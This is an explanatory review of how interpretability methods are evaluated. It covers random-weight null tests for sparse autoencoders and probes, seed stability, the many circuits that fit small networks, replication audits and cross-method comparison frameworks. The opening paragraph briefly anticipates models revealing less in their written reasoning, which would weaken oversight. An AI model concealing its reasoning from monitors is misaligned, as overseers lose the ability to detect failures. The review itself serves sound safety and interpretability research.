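The baselines that now beat interpretability tools on many tasks will get worse if models reveal less in their written reasoning, so some of these tools could overtake them without improving. Potts and Lindsey both expect models to reveal less, though neither can say how quickly this will happen. Researchers who favour full understanding could strengthen their case by using a model's internals to predict failures that behavioural tests have missed, publishing the predictions, and then running the model to see how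 many come true.

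## Rule out chance, instability and rival explanations

An explanation can pass the tests described so far and still be an artefact of the method that produced it. A null test can check for this by running the method where there is nothing to explain. If the method still produces a finding, similar findings elsewhere are weak evidence.

### The dead salmon

The best-known null test comes from brain imaging. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the task. These were false alarms, which appeared because the analysis had not corrected for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing 10,000 spots in a brain where nothing is happening will produce about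 500 of them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a counterpart in AI. The researchers gave the language model BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level. Correcting for the number of tests should remove them. But a probe trained on the same activations also predicted the opinion better than guessing, and this kind of result can survive a correction. A random network's activations still contain information about the words in a review, so a probe can probably learn that "awful" indicates a bad review.

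The fair comparison for a probe is therefore the same probe on a random network. For example, a probe might reach 80% accuracy on a trained model, while probes on 20 random copies average 71% and none exceeds 74%. The effect of training is then 9 points, although the probe beats guessing by 30. The p-value is

p = (1 + random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + random copies) = 1/21 ≈ 0.048

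so 20 copies are just enough for significance at the 5% level.

Other nulls answer other questions.

| Null | What a similar score on it would suggest |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The finding comes from the text or the architecture, not from training |
| One block of layers random | The finding does not depend on what that block learned |
| Activations rotated at random | The finding does not depend on particular neurons |
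| Labels shuffled | The method is flexible enough to fit anything |
| Early training checkpoint | The finding predates most of what the model learned |

Several of these checks need at most one extra pass through the model. Sparse autoencoders take more compute to check, because a new one has to be trained for each random network.

### SAEs on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the weights from before training for some random models, and for others redrew the weights at random with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the feature fires on the highlighted tokens in a passage.

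The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored worse in the smallest. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. A control that gave every token new random numbers each time it occurred scored near chance, so it is possible to fail the test.

The descriptions of features in random models may well be correct. A random network still turns the word "serendipity" into similar numbers whenever it appears, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. Such a feature comes from the text, so it is not evidence of what the model learned.

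Heap and colleagues found that random and trained models did differ on one measure, the entropy of the tokens on which a feature fires. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally often on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Features from random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens, whereas features from trained models fired on more tokens in later layers. But high entropy alone proves little, because the control with new random numbers also had high entropy.

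### Partly random SAEs

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran two evaluations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The first used artificial activations, so they knew the true features, which were 3,200 directions. They made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by adding about 20 of these directions. Each SAE had 3,200 features and the correct sparsity. They then looked for the SAE feature closest to each true direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

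When all the true features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAE types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, which is more realistic, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

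The second evaluation used real activations from Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three kinds in which part of the SAE stayed random:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions that features write are random and fixed.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start random and must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that decide when each feature fires are random and fixed, so training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the directions that features write.

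On each measure, the fully trained SAE scores close to the best partly random one: 0.90 against 0.87 for interpretability, 0.72 against 0.69 for sparse probing and 0.72 against 0.73 for causal editing. Sparse probing here means classifying a text from a single feature, where guessing scores 0.50. The RAVEL test measures causal editing by requiring a change to one attribute of a city and no other. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features.

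| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder does well at probing but poorly at editing, where making no edits would score about 0.5.

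The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these SAEs have almost no chance of representing a given feature, but their calculation covers only exact matches. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, the causal editing score still fell only to 0.68. So the loose constraint doesn't explain the whole result.

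The frozen encoder is the more relevant null for interpretability and probing because both measures depend on when a feature fires. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, so that measure detects some of the effect of training.

Across models, layers and SAE types, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the trained SAEs and the baselines perform equally well. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so the baselines could match them with almost no success at editing.

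### What the random baselines refute

These results are mainly evidence against the metrics. If a partly random SAE scores 0.87 on interpretability, a score of 0.90 does not establish whether an SAE has found the model's own features. A metric that barely rewards real features would give the same result even if the SAE had found them. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a critique of evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs.

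The artificial data are more direct evidence against the features, because there the SAEs missed most of the true features. But those data assume that features occur independently, which they don't in language. Korznikov and colleagues also suggest that TopK's success is an artefact of the artificial set-up, because partly random TopK SAEs matched trained ones on real activations. This doesn't follow, because by their own argument these metrics can't show whether an SAE has recovered the true features.

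They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each metric separately. Each baseline takes about 12 hours to train on one GPU, which is modest for anyone who already trains SAEs.

Better metrics are possible. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested SAEs for image models against labels that people had given to photographs. Their procedure for an attribute such as a bird's striped belly is:

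1. Find up to three features that together fire on the photographs with that label and not on others.
2. Use an image generator to change only that attribute, for instance from solid to striped.
3. Check whether the features for "striped" switch on and those for "solid" switch off.

The first step gives a matching score, and the third gives the TAPAScore. The TAPAScore is the net share of edited images in which the features for the added attribute switch on, plus the net share in which the features for the removed attribute switch off. For example, if the "striped" features switch on in 40% of the edited images and off in 5%, and the "solid" features switch off in 30% and on in 5%, the score is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

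For untrained SAEs and random activations, the TAPAScore fell almost to zero and the matching score fell clearly. Older metrics did worse. One hardly changed, and another, which measures whether similar images stay similar after encoding, was higher for an untrained SAE than for the trained ones. A larger untrained SAE has more features that can match a label by chance, so Klotz and colleagues correct the matching score by subtracting the untrained score.

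A completely untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs, so the new metrics still have to distinguish trained SAEs from the partly random ones. The metrics also need labelled attributes, so a feature that the model uses but nobody has labelled does not raise their scores.

### Repeat the analysis and measure agreement

A finding that beats a null may still change when someone repeats the analysis. A stability test has four steps:

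1. Repeat the whole analysis with new random seeds.
2. Repeat it with other defensible settings, such as a different metric or replacement value.
3. Repeat it with paraphrased prompts.
4. Measure how far the findings overlap, and compare this with the overlap expected by chance.

In an invented example, a researcher searches GPT-2 small for the Mary and John circuit, once for each of three prompt wordings. Each search returns 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The overlap between two circuits is the number of heads in both divided by the number in at least one.

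| Pair of wordings | Heads in both | Heads in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 32 | 0.63 |
| A and C | 16 | 36 | 0.44 |
| B and C | 17 | 35 | 0.49 |

The average overlap is 0.52. Two random sets of 26 heads would share about 26 × 26 / 144 = 4.7 heads, an overlap of 0.10, so the agreement is far above chance. But on average, nearly half of the heads in each pair of circuits depend on the wording. If 14 heads appear in all three circuits, the researcher has good reason to say that those 14 take part, but much less reason to present any of the three lists as the circuit.

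In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting weights, and measured how often each feature reappeared. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called features stable if they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if they reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs.

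| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK (main experiment) | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |

JumpReLU is more stable than TopK at the same reconstruction quality. Longer training made TopK more stable, but about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. These figures may overstate stability in practice, because all the SAEs saw the same data in the same order.

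Stability can also drop sharply when more features are active per token. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Statistics from a single SAE predicted, with an AUROC of 0.87, which features were stable, so researchers might not need to train dozens of SAEs to find out.

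The result also depends on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) includes a stricter measure that counts two features as the same only if they match in both when they fire and what they write. This measure is safer for anyone who plans to steer with a feature as well as describe it.

Unstable features matter less than you might expect from their number. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they fire less often than stable features and that removing them did much less damage, even at four unstable features for every stable one. Their descriptions also referred more often to fragments of words. But unstable features are not pure noise, because as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE. Different seeds seem to divide that region in different ways, so a claim about the region may be reproducible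 even if claims about its individual features are not.

When SAEs were trained on a random GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, although many descriptions still scored well. Stability is therefore a useful null test, but it can't show that a finding is correct. The misleading refusal direction (2, 2), which mixed harm with commands, would come out the same every time if the prompts had the same flaw.

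### Many explanations of one small network

Even a perfectly stable method may return only one of many explanations that fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted these explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

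They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when run alone, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or some 45,500 explanations in total.

The count is so high partly because one neuron can fit several gates. A neuron might output 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. It computes OR if outputs of 1 or more count as "on", and AND if only 2 does. With several such neurons, the possible explanations multiply. Some of these rivals conflict less than they seem to, because this neuron adds its inputs and both gates are coarse descriptions of the sum.

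Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that matched each algorithm's steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms, so the stricter causal test did not single out one algorithm either.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though not beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

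### Replies to the non-uniqueness result

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply, that several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. Physicists have no trouble using two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make identical predictions. The reply works for a stated purpose, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which of 85 circuits to monitor, because the circuits may produce different outputs on new inputs.

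Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria of this kind for mechanistic interpretability. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which shares three authors with the XOR study, points out that many circuits are both faithful and minimal yet incompatible with each other. Sometimes two explanations are mirror images and equally simple, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either.

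A researcher who claims to have found the algorithm a network runs needs evidence that excludes other algorithms. This holds even if, as a realist may argue, the network runs one particular algorithm regardless of what researchers can show.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same results, each with its own remedy. Sometimes the data are too limited to choose between explanations, as with probes, and restricting the allowed explanations helps. In other cases the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour, and only more varied interventions can distinguish their roles. If rival explanations still remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one arbitrarily.

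Another objection is that tiny networks may be unrepresentative. XOR has only four possible inputs, so matching its outputs rules out few explanations, and a language model's behaviour is much richer. Networks trained on several tasks had fewer explanations, which fits this objection. Larger networks had more, which counts against it, but nobody can yet count the explanations in a large model.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an explanation without choosing one. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. If a variant's activations are as similar to the other model's as to those of the model it came from, the two models probably use the same algorithm. A score of 1 means that the test does not distinguish the two models.

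The test separated programs that sort numbers from programs that count them in transformers that the researchers had programmed by hand. They also compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on the Mary and John task. The average score was at least 0.73 within each family but only 0.13 across the two, which agrees with earlier circuit studies. Researchers need a circuit to decide which parts the test can safely alter. If several circuits fit, the result could depend on which one they start from.

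### Shared audits of published claims

Researchers sometimes publish conflicting explanations of the same kind of network. Lan and colleagues describe a case involving small networks trained on group operations, which combine two elements of a set into a third, as when adding hours on a clock. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how such networks work, and in 2024 Stander and colleagues gave a conflicting account. Both papers had passed peer review. Wu and colleagues later found that each was partly right and that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

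To bring such conflicts to light sooner, Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms too small for a paper. Much of this material already exists but is hard to find. For example, someone rechecked the Mary and John circuit with a stricter test and reported in a forum comment that the circuit recovered only a fraction of the original effect.

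The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If a later study refuted one of them, the platform would flag every claim that relied on it. Over time, users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, much as biologists agreed on the minimum information to report about certain gene experiments.

Lan and colleagues argue that standards need not stifle a young field if they are minimal and open to revision. A harder problem is that checking other people's work does little for a career. They suggest public portfolios of reviews and credit for partial contributions, but nobody uses these yet, so we don't know whether they would be enough of an incentive.

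### Re-running the code

Some of this checking can be automated. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) present MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that reads a research report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether they extend to new data or models. They applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research and asked human experts to complete the same checklists as the system.

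The agents found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and 51 that the experts missed. Some of these failures could not be seen in the written report, such as validation code that only checked whether an item was on a list. One project on predicting acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, but the replication got 0.72, and the original had used only a subset of the examples. When Bai and colleagues stopped the agents from running code, or let them read only the report, agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45%.

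More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, so this figure is not an estimate for published papers. The standard was also strict, since an item had to pass in all three runs and even a missing package could count as a failure. The human experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one assessed each project, so the agreement figures need independent confirmation too.

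Running the code can show that a result is reproducible, but it doesn't test whether another explanation fits as well. It might not have settled the dispute over group operations, because both papers' experiments could have reproduced. A new study settled it by comparing the two explanations directly.

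## Compare methods from the two families

The rival accounts of group operations both proposed algorithms for the same kind of network, so researchers could compare them directly. Researchers can rarely do this with methods from different families. A rule extractor returns a list of conditions, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns thousands of features, and a concept bottleneck model is a new classifier. Researchers can't measure these on a common scale, but people can try to do the same task with each.

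### Start from the user's question

A fair comparison uses the same model, task and question for every method. "Which photographs will this classifier call bedrooms?" and "How can I stop it calling hospital rooms bedrooms?" are about the same network, but answering them requires different evidence. The evaluator gives each method separate scores for explanation, faithfulness and control, and records its drawbacks, including any loss of accuracy.

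Rule extraction and SAE training require computation once, while a system that reasons with logic requires it every time someone uses the system. Marra and colleagues note that exact probabilistic reasoning over symbols can require weighted model counting, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways to satisfy a formula and is intractable in general. Developers can compile the rules into a faster form in advance, but that form may be exponentially large. Some programs can stop early and return guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability, so an evaluator should report the time limit along with the accuracy.

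### The five-part framework

Researchers can use SAEs, circuits and steering vectors for the same purpose, such as changing a model's outputs, but they usually judge each by different measures. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed a framework for evaluating mechanistic methods on five dimensions. The first two columns below summarise the framework. The other two suggest how to extend it to rules and concepts, which it does not cover.

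| Dimension | What it measures | Extracted rules | Concept systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the effects of interventions | Applies if the conditions name units in the network | Applies to the step from concepts to answer |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for | Share of inputs that some rule covers | Share of the answer that comes from named concepts |
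| Stability | Whether findings survive new seeds, settings and paraphrases | Whether repeated extractions give the same answers | Whether retrained systems read the same concepts |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Change the activations behind a condition | Change a concept and look for side effects |
| Human interpretability | Whether people predict or repair the model better | The same test | The same test |

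The protocol has five steps:

1. Define the model, layers, behaviour and criteria for success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions, single neurons and supervised probes.
3. Run the method with several seeds and settings.
4. Measure all five dimensions.
5. Report all five, along with failures and comparisons to the baselines.

Human interpretability is the easiest dimension to compare across families because the test doesn't depend on what the method produces. One of its measures, debugging utility, is the increase in the share of model errors that people fix when they have the explanation. Three groups could try to fix the same errors, one using rules, another using SAE features and the third using concepts.

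Two methods can be compared on specificity only if both use the same list of control behaviours. Specificity divides a part's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and on the controls. If the effect is 3.0 on the target and 0.1 on each of 10 controls, specificity is 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75. With 50 such controls, the same part has a specificity of 3.0 / 8.0 = 0.38.

The framework also assumes that the method leaves the model unchanged. Rules or a concept system may replace the model, in which case the evaluation also needs to measure accuracy before and after the change, fidelity to the original network (including on inputs the network gets wrong), and concept accuracy, with a check for leakage.

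Barez and colleagues write that a strong method should do well on all five dimensions. That standard is reasonable for a claim about how a model works, but too demanding for an auditor's summary, which only has to predict the network's answers. Barez and colleagues allow for different priorities, and acknowledge that the full evaluation takes a lot of resources and that thresholds for success may have little theoretical basis.

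### One classifier, three methods

Suppose a property website uses a network to sort photographs into ten kinds of room. The network is right on 900 of 1,000 test photographs. The company is deciding whether to extract rules that describe the network, train an SAE and intervene on its features, or replace the network with a concept bottleneck model. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Measure | Extracted rules | SAE features | Concept bottleneck |
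|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the classifier in use | 90% | 90% | 86% |
| Same answer as the original network | 88% | 96% | 84% |
| Same answer on the original's 100 errors | 45% | 80% | 20% |
| Named concept present when its unit is active | 72% | 78% | 93% |
| People's success at predicting the classifier in use (65% without help) | 79% | 68% | 77% |
| Interventions that have the predicted effect | 35% | 72% | 100% |
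| Errors that users can fix, minus new ones | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Main cost | A few hours of computing | Training the SAE and its random baselines | Concept labels for 5,000 photographs |

For the SAE, "same answer" means that the network's answer doesn't change when its later layers receive the rebuilt activations. The 100% for the bottleneck covers only the step from concepts to answer, where a fixed formula makes the effect of every edit predictable. It does not measure whether the model identifies the concepts correctly.

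An auditor who has to explain the network already in use can rule out the bottleneck, however well it scores. *Predictive Concept Decoders*, a 2025 paper on tools for questioning a model about its activations, makes the same distinction, noting that concept bottleneck models are meant to stand alone, while its own aim is to understand an existing model. Here the bottleneck repeats only 20 of the network's 100 errors, so its reasons would be a poor guide to why the network fails. The rules are the best choice for predicting what the network will do with new photographs, and the SAE is better for investigating its errors.

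An engineer who must keep the network but wants it to make fewer mistakes would also choose the SAE, because editing the rules does not change the network. The choice is closer for a company that could replace the network with the bottleneck. Feature edits would remove 40 of the network's 100 errors and bring accuracy to 94.0%. Concept corrections would fix 84 of the bottleneck's 140 errors and bring accuracy to 94.4%, but staff would have to find each misclassified photograph and correct its concepts. The extra 0.4 points would hardly justify that work unless staff had to check the photographs anyway.

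Averaging the percentages for prediction, intervention and repair gives 38 for the rules, 60 for the SAE and 79 for the bottleneck. This score ranks the bottleneck first for everyone, including the auditor, who can't use it, and the rules last, even for someone who only wants to predict the network. Different weights would change the order, but the users disagree about what the weights should be. It is better to start with requirements that a method must meet, such as "explains the present network" or "loses at most two points of accuracy", and then compare the remaining methods on the measure the user cares about most.

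The SAE column needs a demanding test. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one possible procedure. The researchers trained a linear classifier for ImageNet photographs on a vision model's representations, then froze it and fed it the SAE's reconstruction. They ranked the SAE's features by how much they contributed to the correct class's score, and kept or removed the top few. They take the results as evidence that the features faithfully explain the model.

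That conclusion is too strong if the SAE's decoder is linear, as decoders usually are. The score is then a sum of contributions, so removing the largest ones must lower it. With contributions of 5, 3, 1 and −2, the score is 7, and removing the top two leaves −1. The test usefully shows how few features account for most of the score, but features that are not the model's own units could also pass it. For the room classifier, the engineer should run the network's own later layers and repeat the test on a partly random SAE.

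### No direct comparison yet

A short search of preprints found no study that scores methods from both families on the same model, though it may have missed some. The closest papers combine the two families. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) builds a concept bottleneck from mechanistic findings, and *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) joins a bottleneck to an SAE. Good results from such a hybrid would not show which family better explains an unaltered network.

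An evaluator could compare the methods directly on image classifiers. They could show a classifier the edited image pairs from Klotz and colleagues, check whether the rules, the SAE features and the concept bottleneck each register the change, and then compare the classifier's new answer with each method's prediction. The SAE would need tuning first, because Klotz and colleagues found that a larger dictionary can respond less accurately to such edits.

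### Language models trained to be interpretable

Developers of language models face the same choice between explaining a network and replacing it. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue for replacing it. Their model, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, has about 8 billion parameters and learned to predict text partly through named concepts. An automated pipeline first labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts, from broad topics to writing style.

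Just before the output layer, the model's activations take the form

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

where k̂ comes from the named concepts, û from unnamed concepts that the model learned for itself, and ε is whatever the concepts leave out. The output layer is linear, so the score for each possible token splits exactly into a contribution from each concept and a remainder.

Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness by two conditions. *Agreement* means that an explanation predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance. *Validity* means that training has prepared the model for the altered state the intervention creates. This condition addresses the problem that zero replacement causes in circuit tests. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked words, so masking a word to test its importance gives the model the kind of input it saw in training.

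Madsen and colleagues also require that the explained variables of an "inherently interpretable" model are used to compute its output, that the descriptions of those variables are accurate, and that the variables together account for a stated share of the prediction. This definition requires more than matching outputs, but not an explanation of every internal step. They acknowledge that it leaves open how the transformer gets from the text to the concepts.

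Madsen and colleagues report a concept contribution of 0.876, the share of the prediction that the concepts explain. This is less impressive than it looks, because the measure counts named and unnamed concepts alike, and the model has three times as many unnamed ones. If the named concepts contribute 1 to a token's score, the unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1, the concept contribution is 7/8 = 0.875, but only 1/8 of the score comes from concepts with human-readable names. Forcing the model to do without the remainder would raise the measure to 1.0 without making anything more readable. A separate figure for the named concepts would be much more useful to someone who wants an explanation.

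The performance lost to interpretability is also hard to isolate. Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six older open models of similar size average 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% for LLaMA 2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Steerling-8B scores 46.4%, while the four strongest of the six score 64% to 66%. But those models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so the gap does not measure the effect of interpretability alone.

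Madsen and colleagues come closer to measuring the concept module's effect on performance by training smaller models with and without it. The performance gap was small and did not grow with compute. This trend makes the module look somewhat better than it should, because the list of concepts stays the same size as the models grow. The module makes up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% of Steerling-8B, so the handicap is unusually large in the smallest models and shrinks with scale. Comparing Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model without the concepts would give a clearer answer.

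Building concepts into the model did not make it easy to steer either. After the main training run, Madsen and colleagues tried to amplify concepts by adding the concepts' directions to the activations, but some of the less common concepts never became active, however strong the addition. On a score out of 2 that combined expressing the concept with writing well, steering reached 1.02 and prompting reached 1.16. Further training, part of which taught the model to respond to such additions, raised the steering score to 1.15. That is about the same as the earlier prompting score, but prompting might also score higher on the further-trained model.

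The exact breakdown of each score doesn't contradict this, because it predicts only the effect of changing a concept's activation just before the output layer. Steering adds a direction in earlier layers, so its effects pass through parts of the network that the breakdown doesn't cover.

### Programs recovered from networks

Another intermediate design keeps an ordinary network and tries to turn its internals into a program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, do this for small transformers. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Their method has three steps:

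1. Translate the whole transformer into a program with the same outputs. This requires treating the layers' normalisation steps as linear, and the program grows exponentially with the number of layers.
2. Use interventions to find and remove operations that hardly affect the outputs.
3. Where the outputs allow it, replace the remaining learned matrices with simple operations, such as "look at the previous token".

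For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the full translation had over 16 million lines, while the final program had three lines. This program counts the characters, uses the counts as scores and turns the scores into a prediction.

This differs from ordinary rule extraction because the program is derived from the model's own operations. A line such as "count the characters" is therefore a claim about what the network does, and the interventions in the second step test that claim. NeSyFOLD's rule learner, by contrast, selects whichever conditions best separate the classes.

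Huang and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the program matched the model at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the models on strings of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. On 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, some models could handle the longer strings, and the method recovered programs from them. It also succeeded on 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) for which the models could handle longer strings. It failed for the models that could not handle them.

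Huang and colleagues argue that those models contain no short program. They may well be right, but the method's failure to find one is weak evidence on its own, because the method also failed on five languages where the models did generalise. They accept that it can miss a short program, for instance when the assumption about normalisation is wrong. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a large language model, which learns many tasks at once.

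In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) worked with larger models but explained less of each one. They showed a language model summaries of where each attention head attends and had it write Python programs that predict the pattern from the input text alone. Writing the programs for four models cost about $150 in total. They then chose the best-fitting program for each head, which was nearly always written for a different head. The average overlap between real and predicted attention was 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B.

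A program can have a high overlap with a head and still explain it poorly. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token. If a head puts 90% there and a program puts 100%, the overlap is 0.9 / 1.1 = 82%, even though the program misses everything the head does with the other 10%. Hayes and colleagues therefore also replaced real heads with the programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average.

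The controls help interpret that figure. Programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000% after replacing only 5% to 10% of the heads, so the choice of program matters. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting the heads did more damage than replacing them with programs. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Those heads did so little that almost any harmless substitute would have passed. Even where the programs succeed, they replace only the head's attention pattern, and the network's own weights still determine what the head copies.

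A language model can also read a network's weights without running the network. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated a study by Takehi and colleagues with new networks, using Claude Opus 5.5 instead of GPT-6 Astra. In a null test, Claude identified all 10 untrained networks as untrained. It also named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts. But when asked which language each of three text models had learned, it answered "English" in all 15 attempts, although only one of them had learned English and the other two had learned Python and romanised Japanese.

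Claude was better at changing networks. It edited the weights of the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B and raised the model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 6.7% to 58.1%. All the edits acted at the output. They made the model's choice of words more random and changed the scores of "Wait" and of the marker that ends its reasoning, which probably helped the model stop repeating itself. These edits would score highly in an evaluation of control, but they explain almost nothing about how the model does mathematics.

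### Verdicts by three scientific standards

Lee and colleagues compare families of methods by three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong, which matters to someone trying to repair a known fault. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on different data, which helps expose bad reasoning behind plausible outputs. It is predictive if it specifies what the model will do under new conditions, so people can anticipate failures.

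Their example is a translation model that renders "the doctor" in Spanish as "el doctor", the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data is male, a neuron behind this choice could represent doctors or men. Both readings would fit the results however often someone repeated the analysis on similar data, because their predictions differ only for women who are doctors and men who are not.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
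|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three standards. Lee and colleagues don't argue for each verdict separately or describe a scoring procedure, so the table is best read as informed opinion. It also grades methods on falsifiability, although that depends on how precisely a researcher states the claim.

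The "no" for the reproducibility of SAEs is harsh if it refers to repeated training, since at least half of the features were stable in every type of SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues retrained. It is easier to defend if it refers to new data. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that was found with chat-formatted text and did not carry over to web text.

Probing is rated "yes" for reproducibility, but the text never discusses that row of the table. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that probes for grammar do not generalise across domains. If SAEs fail this criterion because their features don't carry over to new data, probes should be rated "maybe" at best.

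Whether concept bottlenecks deserve a "no" for predictiveness depends on what one wants to predict. If the model's answer is a weighted sum of concepts, one can calculate in advance exactly how changing a concept will change the answer, and Madsen and colleagues count this as a main advantage of the design. But one can't tell from the weights which photographs the model will misread. Lee and colleagues are mainly interested in anticipating failures, so their "no" is fair for that purpose.

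Attention fails on all three counts. That judgment is reasonable for the claim that a heatmap shows why a model gave its answer, since it is hard to say what would refute it, but unfair to more precise claims about attention. For example, Hayes and colleagues' programs predict where a head will attend in new text, and both a poor fit and a sharp rise in perplexity would count against them.

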